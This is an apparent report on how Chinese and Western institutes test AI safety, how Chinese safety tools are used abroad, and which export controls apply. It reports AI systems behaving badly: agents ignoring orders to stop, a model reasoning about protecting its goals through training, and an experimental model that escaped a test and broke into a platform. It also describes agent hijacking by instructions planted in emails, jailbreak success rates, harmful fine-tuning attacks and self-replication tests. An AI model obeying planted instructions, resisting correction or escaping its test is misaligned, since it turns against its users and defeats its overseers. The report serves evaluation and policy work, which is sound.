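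Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control in models from 15 developers over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that each model has a capability score and a safety score, and that the platform reports a Risk Index for each area. The platform also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model that scored 70 for both capability and safety would be excluded if another scored 80 for capability and 60 for safety.

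In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index so far had risen over the past year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The index presumably rises with capability, so these increases don't necessarily mean that safeguards had got worse. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

Concordia AI announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, on 29 May. According to the report, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and according to an August update, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The models may well have become much more dangerous in those months, but the new version may also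 score them differently. Plotting the old and new indices on one graph would require first checking that they use the same scale.

The broadest of the three programmes comes from Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides risk into 94 categories under 20 headings. These include privacy, hate speech, robots, laboratory science and self-replication, with a separate set for industries such as finance and medicine. The team tested 22 models, with and without five kinds of jailbreak.

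Anthropic's Claude models came out safest, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's were level with them or close behind. Meta's Llama models looked safe when testers directly asked for something harmful, but their failure rate rose at least several times under attack. Nearly all the models handled ordinary harmful content well but did worse on newer concerns, such as agents that ignore an order to stop.

Tong and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, and found Speciale less safe on several measures. They take this as support for a trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, especially since Concordia AI compared a much larger group of models and found reasoning models about as safe as others.

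| | Shanghai AI Laboratory, version 1.5 | Concordia AI, first report | ForesightSafety Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 | Models from 15 developers | 22 |
| Main subject | Dangerous abilities and behaviour | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Everyday, severe and industry-specific harms |
| Origin of tests | Its own and foreign | Mostly foreign | Largely its own, drawing on existing datasets |
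| What outsiders can use | Two toolkits, DeepSafe and DeepScan | Scores on an interactive website | The benchmark, on GitHub |

Concordia AI relies heavily on American benchmarks, including CyBench, WMDP (weapons-related knowledge), StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) and MASK (honesty). But it used SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University, to test whether models refuse harmful biology questions. Shanghai AI Laboratory has released more of its own code. According to the project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, DeepSafe bundles more than 25 datasets, including benchmarks from the risk reports, and DeepScan helps diagnose what went wrong inside a model. A foreign group could therefore rerun part of the Shanghai work.

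CAICT's test results can't be compared with foreign assessments of the same models, because the published results don't name the models. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 CAICT announced a broader benchmark that adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The first results of the year covered only agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many couldn't reliably refuse to carry out an unsafe task. The tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies register for tests in June and July, and CAICT then issues certificates and publishes results. If the certificates identify exact model versions, foreign testers will be able to check CAICT's results.

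### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models.

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

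Part of that gap may come from how CAISI ran the models. It used downloaded weights instead of the developers' online services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI probably reached them through their developers' services, which can add filters on top of the model's own training. If so, the American models may have had protection that the DeepSeek models lacked. The comparison is still fair for a business deciding between a DeepSeek model on its own servers and an American online service, but it is less fair as a measure of which developer trains its models better.

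CAISI's later findings on Chinese models have been more favourable, at least on capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released December 2025) and, on cyber tasks, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026). CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed", a milder verdict than it gave the year before on models from DeepSeek, a different company.

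### The "12 times" figure

The best-known claim from the 2025 evaluation is that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. This claim is about agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attack that hides instructions in material an agent may read, such as an email or a website. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise the day's messages, one of them might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

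Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the hijacking claim three days after NIST published it, including the qualifications that the figure is an average and concerns DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528. The comparison was with the American frontier models in the same evaluation. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, but only inside a simulation. CAISI's later writing on hijacking refers to this same test, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

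The ratio doesn't show how often any agent failed. Rates of 12% and 1% would give a ratio of 12, and so would 60% and 5%, which would be much more worrying for users. The hijacking ratio is also easy to confuse with the jailbreak result, which is close to twelvefold too (94 ÷ 8 = 11.75), but a jailbreak gets a model to obey a malicious user, while hijacking turns the model against its user.

The figure also depends on the attacks used. CAISI argued in an earlier post that hijacking tests have to adapt, since a system can resist known attacks and still have other weaknesses. A different set of attacks might have given a ratio of 5 or 20. The evidence supports the claim that R1-0528 was much easier to hijack than leading American models in autumn 2025, but it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's newer models and no evidence about other Chinese companies' models.

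### Is DeepSeek easy to jailbreak?

The tests come closest to a direct comparison on jailbreaking, where the American finding seems to contradict the one from Beijing:

| | CAISI | Concordia AI | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1-0528 | Models up to the third quarter of 2025 | Models including V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale |
| Attacks | A common technique | 31 methods | Five methods |
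| Measure | Share of malicious requests answered | Safety score out of 100 | Attack success rate, plus a ranking over 20 areas |
| Result | 94%, against 8% for American models | Only Claude and GPT models always scored above 80 | DeepSeek close to Claude in the overall ranking |

Concordia AI, in Beijing, also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks more consistently than every other developer's, including DeepSeek's. Its result is less dramatic than CAISI's but broadly agrees with it, so the disagreement isn't simply between China and the United States.

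The gap probably exists partly because the testers used different versions, R1-0528 from May 2025 and V3.2 from December 2025. In its first report, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry had risen and then fallen, so the company may already have been improving its safeguards.

The Beijing ranking also combines results from 20 areas. If they count equally, each contributes only 5% of the total, so a model that handles areas such as hate speech and medical advice well can rank high despite a serious weakness in another. A ranking also doesn't show how safe a model is in absolute terms, since a model that fails under attack half the time might still come third if most others do worse.

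The requests used in a test also affect its results, as Concordia AI's biology evaluations show. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful questions, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio, which also measures refusals of harmful biology questions. Organisations that use different benchmarks should therefore expect their assessments to differ.

Differences in model version and test method could together explain the whole gap between CAISI's findings and the Beijing institute's, but the published results don't show how much each contributes. R1-0528 and V3.2 are both open-weight and the Beijing benchmark is public, so a third party could easily find out by running both models through the same five attacks on the same requests.

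### Broad agreement on self-replication

Chinese and British testers have both studied whether a model could copy itself to other computers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) breaks the process into separate skills in its benchmark RepliBench. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were better at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it.

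Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without supervision. The test covers the model's inclination to do this as well as its ability, and the 2026 version adds a scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination. UK AISI's benchmark doesn't measure inclination. The institute warns that even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model would try to replicate unprompted, or that it would succeed.

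In 2025 both concluded that models had some of the relevant abilities but, for the most part, not all of them. This agreement is useful, but nobody could convert a RepliBench score into one of Shanghai's coloured zones. Clark similarly wrote in Import AI that the findings of the first Shanghai report as a whole "rhyme with" those of Western laboratories. The two sides seem to agree more about which dangers are growing than about how particular models compare.

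### What mutual recognition would require

In March 2026, Zhou Bowen proposed that countries explore ways to recognise each other's evaluation results, but the proposal is far from a working scheme. The standards group he chairs has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The group is also working on two foreign-language translations, so foreign companies will have some chance to influence and read its standards.

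Before Chinese and foreign testers could recognize each other's results, they would need proof that both had tested the same model under the same conditions. For an open-weight model, testers can publish a digital fingerprint of the weight files. They also need to record the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any filters, the tools available and the number of attempts. An agent allowed 100 tries at a hacking task will look more dangerous than the same agent allowed one.

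They would then have to show that they score answers consistently. Each side could grade the same sample of answers, and both could test a few reference models to learn how far their results normally differ. Suppose a model complies with 8% of harmful requests and each laboratory draws its own random sample of 200. The standard error of each result is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200), or about 1.9 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times larger, about 2.7 points. Chance alone could therefore put their results roughly five points apart. It could not explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%, but many rankings depend on gaps of a few points.

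CAISI keeps some benchmarks private, which stops developers from training on them, and nobody should publish a detailed test of weapons knowledge. But a foreign agency can't accept a score from a test it has never seen. The two sides could exchange the less dangerous tests in confidence, or let each other's staff watch the sensitive ones being run. CAICT would also have to tell its counterparts which model got which score.

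Identical scores can lead to different verdicts because Shanghai AI Laboratory measures models against fixed thresholds, whereas CAISI's headline findings mostly compare Chinese models with American ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that frontier companies' published capability thresholds also differ, so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one. Governments could avoid this problem at first by recognising only the measurements and letting each country decide what level of risk is too high.

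Each side would also want assurance that the other's testers are independent. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models. The contributor list in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) shows that Concordia AI wrote the framework with employees of Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. In the United States, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". These connections give each government a reason to check the other's measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

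Political content would probably have to stay outside any agreement. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, while Chinese standards require political control over what models write. The same behavior could therefore pass one country's test and fail the other's, so recognition would have to apply to particular tests, such as those for cyberattacks, and not to a model's overall safety grade.

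Testing a model together is easier than recognising each other's results afterwards, because both sides see the same answers. The American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one kind of risk in one model. That scope would also be manageable for a first joint test with a Chinese institute.

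## How widely researchers elsewhere use the tools

Researchers outside China rely heavily on at least one Chinese safety tool, Peking University's BeaverTails dataset. Foreign use of the other tools is harder to trace, although some have high download figures. No one seems to have systematically counted the users of any of these tools by country. The available evidence is popularity figures, which mix Chinese and foreign users, and individual papers and products whose makers say which tools they used.

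### What each measure can show

A GitHub star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, and the person who adds it may never run the code. The Linux Foundation, which tracks open-source projects, warns that star counts may not reflect actual use and that promotion can inflate them. A fork is a user's own copy of a project's code. People often make one to change something, so a fork suggests more interest than a star, but many forks are never changed.

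Download counts track use more closely, but many downloads are automatic. A company's server that fetches a guard model every time it restarts can add a download each time. Fifty servers that each restart once an hour would add 36,000 downloads in a 30-day month, all for one company. A laboratory that downloads a dataset once and copies it to all its machines adds only one.

A code dependency is much stronger evidence of use, because it means that another program needs the tool to run. But dependency indexes mostly cover software packaged for installation, and researchers often copy code straight from GitHub, so a tool with no listed dependents may still have many users.

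A citation shows that an author knew about a paper, but it may be a passing mention or a criticism. The best evidence that researchers use a tool is an experiment by another group with its code or data, because a reader can check what the group took and whether the result depended on it. This requires reading each paper closely, so such evidence covers only a few cases.

### Stars, forks and downloads

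Most of the GitHub figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, part of an index of open-source projects. Two come from a similar site, SourcePulse, on its pages *SafetyBench by thu-coai* and *Qwen3Guard by QwenLM*. Most of the download counts come from Hugging Face, some from its pages for the accounts Qwen, PKU-Alignment (the Peking University group) and OpenSafetyLab (the SALAD-Bench team). The last three rows are Western tools for comparison: a jailbreak benchmark, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences and Nvidia's dataset for training guard models.

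| Tool | GitHub stars | Forks | Downloads in a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyEdit | 2,723 (Feb 2026) | 344 | 32 (two packages, Feb 2026) | Ecosyste.ms |
| BeaverTails | 185 (Oct 2026) | 6 | 10,600 (dataset, May 2024) | Ecosyste.ms, Hugging Face |
| Safe RLHF | 1,593 (Mar 2026) | 132 | 157,000 (PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, between mid-2024 and late 2025) | Ecosyste.ms, PKU-Alignment |
| SafetyBench | 260 (Feb 2026) | 6 (Nov 2024) | No figure | SourcePulse, Ecosyste.ms |
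| SALAD-Bench | 158 (Aug 2025) | 15 | 1,630 (dataset, Sept 2026) | GitHub, OpenSafetyLab |
| OpenCompass | 7,554 (Oct 2026) | 894 | 3,033 (package, Oct 2026) | Ecosyste.ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 368 (late 2025) | No figure | 1,334,225 (smallest model, June 2026) | SourcePulse, Qwen |
| JailbreakBench | 394 (mid-2025) | 42 | No figure | Ecosyste.ms |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | No figure | No figure | 39,100 (June 2026) | Hugging Face |
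| Aegis 2.0 (Nvidia) | No figure | No figure | 7,760 (June 2026) | Hugging Face |

The dates are up to two and a half years apart, so only large gaps mean much. Even large gaps can depend on whether stars or downloads are counted. OpenCompass has 48 times as many stars as SALAD-Bench, but its package had less than twice as many downloads as SALAD-Bench's dataset. Qwen3Guard had few stars, yet its smallest version alone had over a million downloads in a month. A small guard model needs little compute to run in front of a chatbot, so much of that total may come from companies' servers rather than from researchers.

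OpenCompass's GitHub stars are weak evidence of its use in safety research, because most of its 100-plus datasets test other things, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. The project is active, with 153 new stars and 78 accepted code changes between 22 September and 21 November 2026, according to Trendshift, which tracks GitHub projects. The two dedicated safety benchmarks, SafetyBench and SALAD-Bench, have fewer stars than JailbreakBench, but the gap is not large.

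EasyEdit has 2,723 stars but 32 downloads. The two packages contain only an early development version of its steering tools, and most users probably copy the code from GitHub instead. A better sign of use is the number of people who have reported a problem or asked a question on GitHub, since few people ask for help with software they haven't tried. OpenCompass has had 432 such users, EasyEdit 211, Safe RLHF 46 and BeaverTails eight. Ecosyste.ms also records that EasyEdit's developers closed issues in 12 days on average, which suggests that they support their users.

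Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF had four times as many downloads as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, but only 98 likes on Hugging Face, compared with about 1,750 for HH-RLHF. In May 2024, PKU-SafeRLHF had only 10,100 monthly downloads. A few automated jobs could account for much of the later download count, so it doesn't show that more people use PKU-SafeRLHF than HH-RLHF.

BeaverTails has the clearest record of use abroad of any Chinese tool, though it has the second-fewest stars in the table and its GitHub project has been updated only three times, most recently in 2023. Researchers get the data from Hugging Face, so they have little reason to visit the GitHub page.

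### BeaverTails and harmful fine-tuning

Much of that use comes from research on harmful fine-tuning, which looks for ways to preserve a model's safety training when a user later fine-tunes it on harmful examples. To test a defence, researchers need safe answers to train the model on, harmful answers to attack it with, new prompts to test it on and a judge to grade the results. BeaverTails includes all four, which probably explains much of its popularity in this field.

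*Vaccine* (2024), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, was an early example. The researchers trained a model on safe BeaverTails answers, using a method meant to make that training harder to disturb. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories, with some unsafe BeaverTails answers mixed in, and tested it on 500 BeaverTails prompts.

*Representation Noising* (2024), led from Dalhousie University in Canada, describes a defence that tries to remove the information a model would need to relearn harmful behaviour. The team kept only unsafe BeaverTails questions with unsafe answers, and had a Llama 2 chatbot write a refusal to each question. They used the resulting 18,106 samples both to build the defence and to attack it, so success against that attack doesn't show how well the defence works on unfamiliar material.

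The field still relies on the dataset. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published a new defence from Monash University in Australia in November. A model's loss on harmful data, L, measures how badly it reproduces harmful answers, and an attacker fine-tunes the model to lower this loss. If g is the gradient of the loss at the model's current weights θ, then a small step of length ρ in the attacker's best direction changes the loss to about

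L(θ − ρg/‖g‖) ≈ L(θ) − ρ‖g‖.

The attacker gains about ρ‖g‖ from the step, so the defence trains the model to make ‖g‖ small. The defence also reshapes the loss in other ways that slow fine-tuning. But the researchers can compute g only for the harmful data they have, which is BeaverTails. An attacker with different data has a different gradient, which may still be large.

In one test, a simulated customer fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 23.94% of malicious prompts if it had ordinary safety training, and to 3.72% if it had the new defence. The defence did less well against an attacker who had the weights and used only harmful data. The rate of harmful answers was 1.00% after five passes through the data, 27.47% after 20 and 52.50% after 100. Two older defences ended at about 55%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude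 that their method slows an attack but doesn't prevent it.

These scores depend on BeaverTails for the harmful data, the test prompts and the judge. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that protection may weaken against harms unlike those in the training data. In a separate experiment without BeaverTails, they made a model forget hazardous biology and then tried to teach it back. With a standard method, the model's error rate on a biology test fell from 74% to 49% after three passes through the material. With the new defence added, it stayed at 74%, close to the 75% expected from guessing on four-option questions. This gives the idea behind the defence some support from other data, but the headline results on harmful fine-tuning still rely on BeaverTails alone.

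This problem affects the whole field. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most tests of such defences attack the model with the same kind of data it was trained on, often from BeaverTails, and that nobody has systematically tested other kinds. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) takes its training and attack data from BeaverTails but measures the result on ten prompts of its own. This avoids relying on BeaverTails for the measurement too, but each prompt counts for ten percentage points, so the test can detect only large effects.

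Widespread use of BeaverTails makes results easier to compare, but studies that rely on it also share its gaps. Alpaca-7B generated the dataset's answers, so a defence could do well on BeaverTails and still fail against the more detailed harmful material that a newer model can write.

### WildGuard and other foreign uses

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used Chinese tools to check its own work. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, tested their guard model's ability to recognise harmful answers on four public datasets. Two of these, BeaverTails and the Safe RLHF data, came from Peking University. The competing guard models included BeaverDam, which Peking University released with BeaverTails, and MD-Judge, the judge from SALAD-Bench. These are some of the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

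| Guard model | BeaverTails | Safe RLHF | HarmBench | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 64.2 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 82.4 |
| MD-Judge | 86.7 | 64.7 | 81.6 | 90.4 | 80.9 |
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | 72.1 | 58.4 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.8 | 51.6 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 73.0 |

WildGuard had the best average of any open guard model, 1.5 points ahead of MD-Judge. Excluding the two Peking datasets would widen that lead to 4.5 points. Rao and colleagues don't list either dataset among their training sources, but they did train on prompts from Anthropic. Many BeaverTails questions also came from Anthropic, so the training and test sets may share some questions.

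The Chinese classifier MD-Judge scored slightly higher than the Allen Institute's WildGuard, 76.8 to 75.4, on the institute's own test of detecting harmful answers. WildGuard was much better at filtering jailbreaks, which succeeded 79.8% of the time with no filter, 25.7% with MD-Judge and 2.4% with WildGuard. WildGuard can also check the user's prompt separately.

Nguyen and colleagues used BeaverDam, the BeaverTails moderation model, as the judge in their work on harmful fine-tuning. It was the most accurate of all the guard models on BeaverTails, so it is a reasonable judge for that dataset, but it scored only 58.4 on HarmBench, an American test. Researchers who want to try these defences on different harmful data should therefore change the judge as well as the prompts.

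Promptfoo, an American maker of software for testing AI applications, has built BeaverTails into its product. According to Promptfoo's *BeaverTails Dataset for LLM Safety Testing*, a plugin fetches items from the dataset, removes the safe ones, picks some of the rest at random and checks whether the customer's model handles them properly. The plugin depends on BeaverTails and would need another source of prompts without it. The dataset's licence is non-commercial, so a company that uses the plugin should check whether its testing complies.

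The filtered training set that Kumar and colleagues made at Carnegie Mellon University also depends on Peking University's data. All of these foreign groups borrowed data or classifiers, probably because a dataset is easy to add to an existing experiment, while a training program or testing platform has to replace something the researchers already use. The examples can't show how common such borrowing is, and they offer little evidence about EasyEdit, SafetyBench or OpenCompass.

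### Why citation counts mislead

Citations could extend this evidence to thousands of papers, but whom researchers cite depends partly on country. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, studied 39.35 million publications in all fields from 2000 to 2022. They estimated how much researchers in one country favour work from another, after allowing for the distance between cities and how much each city publishes.

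American and Chinese researchers both strongly favoured work from their own country in their citations. Chinese papers also had a marked tendency to cite American work, while American papers had almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. This pattern held across fields. Other countries also cited Chinese work less than the model predicted, although the gap narrowed over time.

An invented example shows how this affects a comparison of two equally useful tools, one Chinese and one American. Suppose 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 American papers could cite either tool. Among the Chinese papers, 100 cite the Chinese tool and 60 cite the American one. Among the American papers, 100 cite the American tool and 20 cite the Chinese one. The American tool then gets 160 citations, 38% of them from foreign papers, while the Chinese tool gets 120, 17% of them from foreign papers.

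A raw citation count may therefore make a Chinese tool look less useful than an equally good American one. It may also make the tool look more international than it is, since most of its citations could come from China. Separating citations by the citing authors' country would give a better measure of foreign adoption. Joint papers complicate this, because China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025).

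Wu and colleagues' data ends before most of the Chinese safety tools appeared, and AI safety may differ from science as a whole. The bias is probably also weaker for datasets than for ideas. Researchers can easily leave a related Chinese paper uncited, but if they train a model on BeaverTails, they have to name it so that others can repeat the experiment.

### What official testers chose

Governments have mostly built their own testing platforms. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which doesn't include China, ran its pilot joint test on Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. (Moonshot has no connection with the Chinese company Moonshot AI.) Inspect and Moonshot do roughly the same job as OpenCompass. The network's choice is weak evidence of which platform is best, since members had an obvious reason to use software that they controlled and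 whose developers they could contact.

Official testers can run a Chinese benchmark on Inspect, a British platform, because its companion library includes Zhejiang University's SciKnowEval. A Chinese research group that wants foreign governments to use its benchmark may have more success adding it to Inspect than persuading them to adopt OpenCompass.

### Chinese models as research subjects

Foreign researchers use Chinese open-weight models far more than Chinese safety tools. Nguyen and colleagues used both. They used BeaverTails as a safety tool, and they attacked and defended Alibaba's Qwen models alongside Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Counting every paper that tested Qwen as a use of Chinese safety research would greatly overstate how widely that research is used.

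Hugging Face showed 5.18 million monthly downloads for DeepSeek-R1 in June 2026. That is almost four times as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard and over 3,000 times as many as SALAD-Bench's data had in September. According to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight. Most of this use is unrelated to research, but it gives researchers another reason to study these models.

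Researchers also turn to open-weight models when companies restrict access to their proprietary models. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it hard to get special access to these models. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

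In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They found this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's service, but anyone could download the Qwen model and look for the cause inside it.

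In October 2026, the London safety laboratory Apollo Research published "GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior", a study of a newer Chinese model from Z.ai. It found that the model occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding is important for alignment research, but it doesn't show that foreign researchers have adopted Chinese safety methods.

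## What export rules and release limits allow

The United States and China both exclude technology that is already public from their export controls, so export law does little to stop anyone from downloading BeaverTails or EasyEdit. Private exchanges, such as one laboratory sending another an unpublished test set, are harder. In China, publishing something new can also count as an export. Some of the Chinese rules are from an October 2026 draft, so some of the answers below may change.

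### Published research under US law

The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American goods, software and technical information, apart from purely military items. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, and so does giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States.

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes anything "published", which means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Code posted on a public website counts as published. The section also lets a researcher send an unpublished manuscript, algorithm or dataset to co-authors, reviewers or others doing fundamental research, as long as the researcher intends to publish it if a journal or conference accepts it.

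Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, its results are ordinarily shared widely, and the researchers haven't agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national security reasons. A professor in Pittsburgh could therefore build a safety dataset with a colleague in Beijing without a licence. But the exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology brought into the project, so the professor couldn't share a company's controlled chip designs.

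The regulations do not apply to excluded material, so it can go even to recipients they would otherwise restrict. Unpublished material that no specific control covers is still subject to the regulations. It falls into a residual class called EAR99, which usually needs no licence for China but may need one for particular recipients.

It is less clear what counts as a restriction on sharing. BeaverTails' licence forbids commercial use but lets people share the data, so the dataset is probably "published". A dataset whose owner approves each user and forbids them to share it probably isn't. The text of the regulations supports both readings, but officials have not confirmed either for safety datasets.

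### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List names organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sending them items covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can require a licence, and for many Chinese organisations every covered item requires one, including EAR99 software. The US Commerce Department often reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

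The list controls what people send to an organisation, but it doesn't forbid reading the organisation's papers, downloading its code, testing its models or writing a paper with it. Some conferences, however, have set their own rules. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2 even though the model's developer, Z.ai, is on the department's list.

An American engineer who fixes a bug in a listed laboratory's code can post the fix on GitHub without a licence, because it is then published and outside the regulations. She probably needs a licence if she emails the fix privately and doesn't intend to publish it.

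Several organisations in the Chinese safety field were on the list by the end of 2025:

| Organisation | Added | Connection with safety tools |
|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology | 2015 | Helped add an editing method to EasyEdit |
| Huawei | 2019 | Staff co-wrote Align-Anything |
| Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2022 | Part of the academy, which studies model editing and safety |
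| University of Science and Technology of China | 2024 | Co-developed AlphaEdit |
| Z.ai (listed under its earlier name, Zhipu) | January 2025 | Staff co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | March 2025 | Member of the national safety association |

Tsinghua, Peking, Zhejiang and Fudan universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list at that time. Americans therefore needed no licence to send even unpublished EAR99 material to the organisations that produced most of the main tools.

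The list changes often. In June 2026, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade digest from a Shenzhen government centre, reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies. A US rule of September 2025, described in Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, also extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The department suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025, so anyone dealing with a listed organisation's spin-off needs to check whether the rule is back in force.

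### Model weights and the 2026 order

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first rule to control exports of AI model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights were published. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it.

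A year later, the department controlled two commercial models in a different way. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that otherwise wouldn't require one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

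Anthropic then shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A US official confirmed the letter. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

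According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the concern behind the order was a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, traces the order to an Amazon report that researchers had bypassed Mythos 5's guardrails. In both accounts, the order followed from a jailbreak, a standard kind of safety finding.

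The legal basis is disputed. The online law journal Just Security says that such letters usually concern particular recipients who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and that the government doesn't publish them. It calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

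The order could not easily have applied to a published safety tool, because an "is informed" letter adds a licence requirement for items subject to the regulations, and published software isn't. This follows from the text, but the department has apparently never said so about published AI weights, and the Anthropic letter shows that it is willing to read its powers broadly.

### China's Announcement No. 48

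China's catalogue of controlled technologies divides them into prohibited ones, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need an export licence. Under China's technology export regulations, an exporter of restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent from the government before starting substantive negotiations with the foreign partner. The government has 30 working days to decide on the application for that letter. Technologies not in the catalogue can be exported freely, although the contracts may need to be registered.

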